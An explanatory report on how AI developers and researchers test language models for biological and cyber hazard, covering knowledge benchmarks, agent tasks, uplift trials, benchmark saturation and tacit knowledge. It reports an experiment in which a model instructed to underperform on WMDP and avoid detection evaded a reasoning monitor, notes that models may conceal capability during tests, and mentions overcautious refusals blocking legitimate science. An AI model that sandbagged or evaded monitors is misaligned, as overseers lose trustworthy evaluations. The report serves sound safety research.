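# Knowledge Tests, Agent Tasks and Human Uplift Trials as Evidence of AI Hazard

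## What the evidence is meant to show

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers test whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help people cause mass harm. Much of this testing concerns biology and cyber attacks. The fear is that a model could help someone make and release a dangerous virus, or could itself find and exploit weaknesses in software.

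Two results from 2025 in biology seem to point in different directions. Early that year, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of practical laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from that summer in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use o3 and other leading models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core of the workflow (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could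 easily explain.

The two findings are compatible because the first concerns what a model can answer and the second concerns what people can do with a model's help. Neither is an estimate of how likely an attack is. An attack requires someone who intends harm, has the capability, obtains the materials and equipment, and carries the act through to the end. If any of these is missing, the attack fails. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides a biological attack into ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification of the effects. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* names physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one.

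The three kinds of AI test considered here bear mostly on different parts of the capability link, and none measures intent. Written questions show what information a model could supply. Tasks that a model carries out alone show what it can do without a skilled person. Experiments with volunteers show how much a model increases the volunteers' capability. Those at a laboratory bench come closest to the completed act, but the match is still partial. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and reagents, so their result leaves open whether a novice could obtain either.

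In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to imagine that the trial was repeated and that AI multiplied novices' success by five. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they imply that the other steps needed to cause an outbreak would keep much of the gain in lab success from adding to the risk.

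### The kinds of test

In a **knowledge test**, a model answers written questions that have fixed answers and does not have to carry out any task. An everyday equivalent is an exam on tax rules. The exam is a recall test if its questions cover facts anyone can look up, such as the filing deadline. It is a troubleshooting test if people taking it are given a description of a rejected return and must work out which entry caused the tax office to reject it.

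In an **agent task**, researchers give the model tools, such as a web browser and the ability to run programs, assign it a multi-step job, and score the result. With taxes, they would give the model a folder of receipts and a login, then check whether it submits a correct return. Researchers often call both knowledge tests and agent tasks "evaluations", "evals" or "benchmarks", which hides a large difference between them.

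**Uplift** is how much better people do with AI than with other resources, usually the internet. An **uplift trial** measures it by comparing people who have AI with a control group without it. For example, a researcher could recruit two hundred people who have never filed a tax return, give a random half of them a chatbot, and count the correct returns in each half. An uplift trial is called an on-screen trial if the outcome is a written plan, an answer or a program, and a laboratory trial if the outcome is physical work at the bench.

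Most of a cyber attack can be carried out on a computer, so an agent task can cover one from the first search for a weakness to the theft of a file. In biology, a model can use a computer to design, plan and order materials, but somebody still has to do the bench work.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple formula for uplift in harmful tasks:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

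A U of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a U of 5 means that people succeeded five times as often with it. For the workflow in the 2025 laboratory trial, U is 5.2 divided by 6.6, or about 0.79. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked. Readers also need the raw success rates, because a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give U = 5, though the second would be far more alarming.

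Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition, in which the AI works alone. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether the volunteers contributed anything or only passed on what the model produced. The AI-alone condition is effectively an agent task, and for cyber attacks it may be the more important measurement.

Uplift also depends on the baseline. As of May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* explains that a fixed year is attractive because, if the baseline improves along with the models, measured uplift can stay flat while the absolute level of help keeps rising. It also warns that a fixed year may be too rigid in the long run, and it leaves the choice open.

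### Who would do the harm

A threat model describes who would do harm, what steps they would take, and where AI would help. Developers use threat models to set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will add safeguards. Three types of actor recur in biological threat models.

A novice trying to make a known pathogen would have little or no laboratory training, so AI would have to supply nearly all the expertise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biology at meaningful help to a person with a basic technical background in creating a known threat. A trained biologist can already work at a bench and may have a laboratory, so AI would fill gaps or save time. Microsoft's "medium" level, in the forum's table of May 2025, covers some assistance to someone with PhD-level education in developing a known threat.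 An expert team, perhaps inside a state programme, already has skill and money, and the worry is that AI would help it make something new. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat.

Companies revise these definitions. Anthropic (2026) changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern".

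Evidence about one actor transfers poorly to another. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* makes this point about dangerous knowledge in general. It lists money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words) as constraints that differ between actors, so the same information can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state and harmless in those of a would-be bioterrorist. A trial on novices therefore cannot show that a model is safe to make available to experts.

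Sources disagree about which actor matters most. The case for watching novices is that there are many of them. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, observes that the years of training required have kept the pool of potential attackers small, and that AI is lowering this barrier. The case for watching experts is that they are already closer to being able to carry out an attack. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that expert uplift matters more and comes first. SecureBio also guesses, in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, that the first offenders would be people who could almost manage without AI. The Frontier Model Forum found that developers fully agreed only on the need to measure uplift for low-skilled actors. Novices are also easier to recruit, and METR expects trials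 with expert teams to be substantially harder to run. The field's largest laboratory trial thus studied novices, who are the easiest actors to study but not necessarily the most likely to succeed.

Threat models for cyberattacks may not depend on human skill at all. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability if it automates either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

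### What a score can establish

Construct validity is how far a test measures what people take it to measure. It is a concern here because researchers can't measure a capability directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts this with measuring a person's height. Researchers have to infer the ability to help someone produce a virus from performance on tasks they chose to represent it.

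*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a test into a phenomenon, a task that represents it, and a metric that scores the task. It also distinguishes several ways a test can fall short. A test lacks content validity if its task leaves out important parts of the phenomenon, and it lacks predictive validity if its score doesn't forecast later performance. A written virology test has reasonable content validity if the phenomenon is practical virology knowledge. But if the phenomenon is making a virus, the test leaves out handling cells, choosing and buying materials, and persisting for weeks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the developers of a language model, makes the same distinction when it describes the Virology Capabilities Test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

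Tests of language models often lack evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 such tests. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity. The review covered tests of everything from reasoning to code generation, so these figures describe language model tests in general, not tests of hazardous knowledge in particular.

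Weak construct validity undermines claims that a model has a capability more than claims that it lacks one. Suppose that producing a virus requires, among many other things, working out why a batch of cells has died. A model that cannot answer questions about dead cells cannot coach a novice past that point, so a low score is reassuring even though the test covers a small part of the job. A high score removes that reassurance, but it does not show that the model can help with the rest of the job. METR describes how this happened in practice. Companies could use biology tests to help rule out risk while models scored below experts, but once models had outscored experts on most of those tests, companies could no longer use the scores to clearly rule it out.

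A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model's best performance out of it, which is called elicitation. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because better tools and techniques keep appearing. SecureBio adds that a model may recognise a test and conceal what it can do.

Human trials can also fail to rule out a hazard because a small trial may find no significant difference when a real one exists. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to offer "no significant difference" as proof of safety, and to show instead that the effect lies within limits fixed in advance. They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. SecureBio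 agrees, but false alarms also do harm. METR points out that overcautious safeguards stop models from answering legitimate scientific questions.

### A hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio ranks the evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers. The lowest tier is theoretical arguments, which draw on the obstacles that defeated past bioweapon attempts, interviews with experts, or forecasts. These arguments take few resources to produce, and they brought the first researchers and money into the field. But they do little to persuade a sceptic who doubts that an AI's skill in, say, programming will carry over to biology.

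The second tier is evaluations, which range from multiple-choice exams to agent tasks in a simulated research environment. Researchers can repeat them on every new model at modest cost. The third tier is real-world uplift studies. SecureBio judged only the 2025 trial at Active Site, the research group behind Hong and colleagues' work, to be large enough to qualify. On-screen trials don't clearly fit any tier, since they involve real people but no real laboratory. The fourth tier is incidents and near-misses. Even an incident might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to establish that the attacker would have failed without AI. The inquiries into the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and into the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo took years.

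This ranking is modeled on drug development. A chemist may have a theory of why a compound should work. In vitro studies, which test the compound on cells in a dish, are an affordable check between theory and the clinic, and a clinical trial then shows what it does in patients. SecureBio likens evaluations to in vitro studies. The comparison holds for cost and realism but is weaker elsewhere. A drug is still the same compound when it reaches the clinic, whereas four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. SecureBio also accepts that decisions about biological risk will have to be made with more uncertainty than drug approvals, since waiting for the top tier of evidence means waiting for an attack.

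SecureBio builds evaluations and wrote the piece partly to defend them, but it ranks uplift studies higher. A more serious limitation is that the ranking fits biology better than cyber attack. An agent that breaks into a realistic copy of a company network has done most of what an attacker would do, so that result belongs above the second tier. Evidence from a higher tier also doesn't help if it addresses the wrong question. A government worried about an expert team learns little from a lab trial with novices, however well the researchers ran it.

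### The decisions at stake

Developers have committed in advance to some responses. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model that reaches High in biology needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development, and OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's safety policy by the research institute GovAI, lists the protections Anthropic attaches to its chemical and biological thresholds: classifiers that guard against dangerous use, access controls, and security measures.

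Different kinds of evidence play different roles in these decisions. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers, and it reserves "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies, for checking what the automated scores indicate. An internal advisory group then makes a judgement based on all the available evidence. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers a single evaluation unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

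A developer can also act before it has established that a model has a dangerous capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had yet to release (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It tightened security around the model, paused internal work on it that did not meet the new requirements, and arranged further testing with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

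The amount of evidence a release decision needs depends partly on whether the developer can reverse it. METR notes that if a later trial finds a problem, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it keeps on its own servers. It cannot do so once outsiders have downloaded the model.

Funders and governments also decide where to send research money and staff. They can fund better tests, repeated trials, safeguards or defences against an outbreak, and skilled people are scarce for all of these. METR considers a shortage of skilled people a bigger obstacle to more laboratory trials than cost, and it wants work on expert trials to begin now because the methods for these will take time to develop.

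## Written tests of hazardous knowledge

AI developers test for biological hazards mostly with written questions. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers' biological evaluations for the research institute Epoch AI. Automatically graded knowledge tests were the most common type. The three tests that appeared most often were the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench) and the Virology Capabilities Test. Developers can compare scores on all three across companies, but the tests differ a good deal in the knowledge they require.

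### Recall and troubleshooting

Two invented questions about bread show the main difference. The first is a recall question with one right answer:

> At about what temperature does baker's yeast die?
>
> A. 5 °C
> B. 25 °C
> C. 60 °C
> D. 150 °C

The answer is C, and a baker could look it up. The second is a troubleshooting question, and a correct answer must include every true statement and no false ones:

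> A baker makes two doughs from the same flour and the same packet of yeast. For the first, she stirs the yeast into water that has just boiled. For the second, she uses water from the same kettle after it has cooled to lukewarm. Both doughs stand in a warm kitchen for ninety minutes, and only the second rises. Which statements are true?
>
> A. The yeast in the packet was already dead.
> B. Hot water killed the yeast in the first dough.
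> C. The first dough will rise if she leaves it for another ninety minutes.
> D. Kneading fresh yeast into the first dough after it has cooled will probably make it rise.
> E. The flour was unsuitable for bread.

B and D are true. Knowing when yeast dies helps, but the solver also has to notice that the second dough rules out bad yeast and bad flour, and then work out which repair would succeed. WMDP's biology questions mostly resemble the first example, and the Virology Capabilities Test resembles the second.

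### A test built for removing knowledge

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) present four-choice questions on biology, cyber attack and chemistry. They report 4,157 questions, but the released set is smaller. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cyber security and 408 on chemistry.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They began with threat models, then asked what an attacker would need to know at each step. They couldn't publish the most dangerous knowledge, so they wrote questions about its precursors, components and closely related topics. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question contained sensitive information.

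The test is meant to measure hazardous knowledge and to support unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Researchers who try this need a public test to check that the knowledge has gone. Li and colleagues also offer an unlearning method called CUT. It pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards that of a model told it is a novice and away from that of a model told it is an expert. It also penalises changes in the model's activity on ordinary text.

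On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the method also removed knowledge that an ordinary student would need.

This second purpose may explain the style of the questions. Ho and Berg find that the questions often resemble a science quiz, and suggest that the writers were not trying to capture practical laboratory knowledge. Li and colleagues, however, say the biology questions cover some tacit knowledge, including the kind needed to troubleshoot experiments. The cyber questions are less factual. By the paper's count, about two thirds concern finding weaknesses and preparing attacks, and many require the model to interpret program code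 or network data.

Li and colleagues also tested whether WMDP's public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive ones. They gave two models, before and after unlearning, 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Each time, accuracy on the withheld questions was close to accuracy on the public ones, so the public questions do seem to represent more sensitive questions of the same kind. The check supports only that conclusion, because both sets are multiple choice and neither tests whether a model can help someone carry out a task.

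### Planted errors and select-all answers

The research organisation FutureHouse designed LAB-Bench to test whether models could be useful assistants to biologists, not to measure hazard. Its multiple-choice questions cover working with genetic sequences, reading figures and planning experiments. The ProtocolQA section comes closest to testing troubleshooting. For it, FutureHouse took published laboratory procedures, planted a serious error in each, and described the result of following the faulty version. The model has to choose the correction.

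Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make in laboratories. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. This second objection is weaker than it seems, because someone following a correct protocol can still make mistakes and would then need the same diagnostic skill.

OpenAI has changed ProtocolQA to make it harder and more realistic. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company turned 108 questions into open-ended ones, so the model must propose a correction instead of choosing one. OpenAI also built a separate test, TroubleshootingBench, around unpublished procedures. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, altering any that came from publications. They then wrote three questions about each, with subtle or realistic mistakes instead of the glaring ones in ProtocolQA.

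The Virology Capabilities Test, built by SecureBio, has 322 questions. Virologists with PhDs, or studying for them, wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a detailed laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. The topics include isolating viruses, growing cells and altering genes. SecureBio chose virology methods that could be used for both research and harm, and left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

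Ho and Berg consider the virology test substantially more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. Its writers aimed for questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet, and many depend on tacit knowledge relevant to making animal viruses. LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general, and WMDP covers hazardous topics in a textbook style. The virology test is also much harder, and some of its questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on.

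### What guessing earns

The scoring rule makes a large difference to how a percentage should be read. On a four-choice question, a guesser is right one time in four. On a select-all question with $n$ statements, each statement is either in or out of the answer, so there are $2^n$ possible answers and only one is right:

$$P(\text{right by guessing}) = \frac{1}{2^n}$$

Random guessing gets a four-statement question right 6.25% of the time and a ten-statement question right about 0.1% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of questions of every length from four to ten statements, it would score about 1.8%.

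A score of 30% is therefore barely above chance on WMDP but far above chance on the virology test. Suppose a model can answer a share $k$ of WMDP's questions and picks at random among the four options on the rest. Its expected score is then $k + (1-k)/4$. On this assumption, GPT-4's 2024 score of 51.8% on the cyber questions would mean that it could answer about 36% of them without guessing. Its 81.6% on the biology questions would correspond to about 75%, and its 59.7% on chemistry to about 46%.

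Select-all scoring has the opposite effect and makes competent people look ignorant. Someone who judges each statement correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, gets the whole question right with probability $p^n$, where $n$ is the number of statements. On a question with six statements, a person who judges 78% of statements correctly would score about 22%, roughly what virologists scored on the test. A model that judges 91% correctly would score about 56%, roughly what the best model of September 2026 scored. These figures are only illustrations, because real questions vary in length and the statements within one are seldom independent. They suggest that the gap between experts and models is narrower, statement by statement, than the headline scores imply.

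### Models against experts

SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts to answer questions in their own specialities, with internet access. They scored 22.1% on average, and an expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%.

Models passed that average some time ago. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, an unofficial tracker, lists scores of 35% for OpenAI's o1 (released December 2024), 44% for o3 (April 2025) and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. Among the models SecureBio had already tested, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had also outscored every expert. The comparison is slightly uneven because experts often answered only some of the questions, while the model answered them all.

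OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported a score of 55.78%. SecureBio tested a pre-release version and measured 57.8%, the highest score it had observed. Astra scored 57.7% on VCT-v2, a later version of the test. The best score has risen by about 14 percentage points in the 17 months since o3 and is now about two and a half times the experts' average.

The virology test is one of four that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological threat. Astra's results vary more across the four tests than its virology score alone suggests.

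| Test | Questions | Expert comparison | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% (80th percentile) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

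On the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, Astra scores below a strong scientist even when its refusals count as correct answers. The 19 scientists in that comparison had PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, but the questions cover common published procedures, which sound easier than the specialised ones in the virology test. The format is one possible reason for the low score, because thinking of a good correction, as a person at a bench must, is harder than recognising one among four options. But format can't be the whole explanation, since models do better on open-ended questions than on select-all ones in the virology test, as Ho and Berg note.

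Refusals also complicate the scores. Developers train models to decline some questions about dangerous biology, so an answer marked wrong may reflect a refusal rather than ignorance. Astra's two scores on the tacit knowledge test, which OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, differ by the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions because they count refusals differently. Astra is well below the experts if refusals count as failures, but above them if refusals count as successes. OpenAI prefers to count them as successes because it wants a cautious upper bound. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which would give Astra about 86% on this test.

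Excluding refusals from the score can also mislead, because the remaining questions may be easier. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions on its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a written test about especially dangerous viruses. Opus 4's high score on that test is therefore based on a small and unrepresentative set of questions.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Biology tests have saturated quickly. Ho and Berg plotted scores on public multiple-choice tests and found that models mostly scored below experts in early 2023. By June 2025, models clearly outscored experts on most of the tests and were approaching perfect scores. WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated by then, but the virology test was not.

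Much of the data behind that chart came from a 2025 comparison by Lennart Justen, who found that leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. More came from a 2025 comparison by Dev and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, who also found that leading models outperformed experts on various biology tests. Their work supplied part of the human baseline for WMDP's biology questions.

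A model can beat experts on a test without saturating it. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 called the virology test saturated because the model had exceeded the expert average. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was 43.8%, and it was implausible that more than half the questions were flawed or unanswerable, so the test could still distinguish better models from worse ones. The later rise to 57.8% supports their view.

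Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report, look at saturation one task at a time. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In a common version of the theory, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between ability $\theta$ and difficulty $b$:

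$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If $a = 1$, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and a model two units more able has an 88% chance, so the question easily separates them. Models four and six units above the question's difficulty have chances of 98.2% and 99.8%, so the question barely separates them, even though their abilities also differ by two units.

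Ellison and colleagues find that many tasks in dual-use biology tests no longer help distinguish between models. Recent gains are concentrated in a smaller group of difficult tasks that still do, and they expect these tasks to matter most for real-world risk. An average over all tasks can therefore hide progress, because the easy tasks add points to every model's score.

Harder tests may not stay useful for long either. OpenAI is considering retiring both TroubleshootingBench and its tacit knowledge test because they may be close to saturation. Top scores on SecureBio's newer tests also show signs of levelling off. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Astra scored 65.9%, against 66.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On World Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a handful of experts possess, Astra scored 61.6% and Sol 67.6%. These results could reflect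 a limit in the questions, a difference in which ones each model refused, or a real lack of progress in written biology, and the scores alone don't show which. SecureBio now posts its results for nine companies' models on a public dashboard, partly to detect when its tests saturate.

Written tests have become less important for assessing cyberattack capability. OpenAI judged Astra's cyber capability largely on agent tasks, such as turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and on testing by experts.

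### What developers disclosed

In their review of June 2025, Ho and Berg counted knowledge tests as four of Anthropic's ten biological evaluations of Claude Opus 4, two of OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini, and four of Google DeepMind's five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta reported that it had tested its Llama 4 models but gave almost no detail. As far as Ho and Berg knew, the other four companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not said whether they had evaluated their models for biological risk.

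The public tests were the easiest to interpret because anyone could read sample questions. The other evaluations were often opaque. For example, Anthropic ran an on-screen trial of whether Claude helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, and set a fivefold improvement as the level of significant additional risk. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%. This is impossible if scores stop at 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the scale's range or the marking scheme. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk threshold for any individual evaluation.

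Companies can legitimately withhold some of this, because a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker. But Ho and Berg found omissions that this risk does not explain, such as how hard the testers had tried to get the model's best performance and whether the people probing it were experts. A developer also has a motive to test lightly, since a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delays. Ho and Berg would trust outside testers more. RAND's three published analyses covered more than 30 models in total, but outside tests were less frequent than model releases, and some of the published results did not name the models.

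*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard called STREAM. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked, which suggests that companies could disclose more without much difficulty. OpenAI has since done so in its September 2026 report on Astra, which gives an indicative threshold for each of the four tests in the table and scores before and after adjustment for refusals.

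### What a low or a high score shows about the model

Li and colleagues take a low score on WMDP as a sign that a model probably lacks hazardous knowledge. But a model can also score low because it refuses to answer, as Astra does on the tacit knowledge test, or because it deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a sample of 400 WMDP questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra had failed on purpose. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can hide knowledge but not that it tends to do so. Still, a developer relying on a low score needs some other reason to believe that the model was trying.

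A low score also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. After Li and colleagues used CUT on Mistral-7B, an open model, further training on computing text restored its accuracy on the cyber questions. Anyone who can download a model can train it further, so a low score gives less lasting reassurance about an open model than about one that stays on a company's servers.

A model can score highly on recall questions by reproducing published facts without understanding them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has memorised a fact may do as well as one that grasps the concept, and that many of their biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. They also describe some of the material as readily available online to a low-skilled person, so a high score is weak evidence that the model would help someone more than a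 search engine would.

A high score on factual questions no longer distinguishes the most advanced systems. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge that is not about hazards, a model small enough to run outside a data centre scored 85%, close to several of the leading models. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) reports that models handle established biology well but struggle with findings published after their training. That weakness matters more for an expert team trying to make something new than for a novice copying a known method.

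A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test is stronger evidence. It shows that a model given a written account of a failed experiment and a list of possible explanations separates true statements from false ones more reliably than virologists do in their own specialties. But the person who wrote the question had already noticed the failure, chosen the relevant details and supplied the possible answers. The test also doesn't show whether the model would give a user the right advice at the right moment, a limitation Li and colleagues note in their own multiple-choice questions.

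Researchers disagree about how much more than this the scores show. Ho and Berg give the virology result special weight because the questions are difficult and practical, but they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from any test in this format. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* likewise finds it unclear what the rising scores mean for risk to society. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, worry more about underestimating the risk. They argue that inadequate tests and too much faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. The scores don't settle this disagreement, but they do narrow it. If Astra failed to help someone through a virology experiment, a lack of written troubleshooting knowledge would now be an unlikely reason.

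## The argument that knowing is not doing

Some biosecurity researchers accept that models outscore virologists on written tests but doubt that this makes an attack much more likely. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A biological attack causes harm only if the attacker completes a whole chain of steps.
2. Several of those steps depend on skill, equipment and materials that text does not supply.
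3. Therefore, a model's knowledge does not show that someone using it could complete the chain.

According to this argument, a high test score can't establish that a model is dangerous. That doesn't mean the model is safe, though sceptics sometimes conclude that it does.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into much the same stages as the Frontier Model Forum does, and calls the sequence a "biorisk chain". It argues that information from a chatbot helps mainly near the start, and that the later steps need specialist training, a well-resourced laboratory and materials. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

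They also reviewed the studies then available on chatbots and attack planning. No study comparing chatbots with the internet had reported a clearly significant gain, and they knew of none that connected better information to success at the later steps. They concluded that current models posed no immediate risk and asked researchers to study the whole chain instead of only what models know.

Their recommendation is sounder than their reassurance, because if nobody has studied how information affects the later steps, the effect could be large or small. The newest models in the studies they reviewed were GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. Four of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI developers with a commercial interest in how strictly governments regulate models.

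### What tacit knowledge includes

The premise about skill relies on the idea of tacit knowledge, which in the natural sciences is most closely tied to Michael Polanyi. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), he argued that science depends not only on explicit methods but also on know-how passed down through traditions and learned practices.

Tacit knowledge covers several things, and AI may affect them very differently. A bread recipe might not mention that the kitchen should be warm because the writer took it for granted. The writer could add this in one sentence, and a chatbot could tell anyone who asked. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily know-how, such as recognizing by feel when dough has been kneaded enough. It is much harder to describe, and reading a description doesn't train the reader's hands.

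Laboratory work requires practical skill as well as knowledge. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire through hands-on mentoring. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately takes practice.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, explains that a team builds up communal knowledge that no single member fully has and that tends to disappear when the team splits up. Individuals also have skills they are unaware of. They can't write these down, but a colleague who works beside them for long enough may pick up the skills without either person noticing.

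Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) uses a harmless example from physics to introduce expertise that people pass on through direct contact. Russian scientists reported unusually precise measurements of the quality of sapphire, and laboratories in the United States and Britain could not reproduce them for two decades. The editorial nevertheless calls the significance of such expertise "moot".

The Virology Capabilities Test covers only know-how that its question writers could put into words. High scores therefore show that models have a good deal of the know-how that people can write down, but the scores don't measure whether a user has steady hands or an experienced team.

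### Evidence from past weapons programmes

The best historical evidence for the sceptics comes from a Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it, then sent samples and extensive protocols to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. As Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts, the plant took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, expertise and surroundings took another three years of experiments, and the result still differed from the original. Staff at another facility also needed on-site help from the designers of a Soviet smallpox weapon before they could produce it.

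Her 2014 book covers the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and that of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, according to the review *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015). In an earlier article, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she finds that poor organisation and management held back small programmes as well as large ones. Secrecy made this worse by limiting how freely members could share knowledge.

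Kathleen Vogel, then at Cornell University, reached a similar view in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*. The book's case studies include Soviet anthrax, Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories and two experiments with synthetic genomes, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. In a 2013 talk written up by Patel, Vogel argued that analysts concentrate on written knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge needed to use it.

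Stepnogorsk is persuasive because the staff had the written instructions and the samples but still could not produce the weapon. Unlike a written protocol, the visiting scientists could answer questions, demonstrate techniques and notice mistakes. A chatbot can also answer questions and perhaps notice some mistakes, so the case doesn't show how much of the visitors' help a chatbot could replace. The plant was also producing a weapon for a state arsenal, and someone trying to start an outbreak with a contagious virus might need to produce far less.

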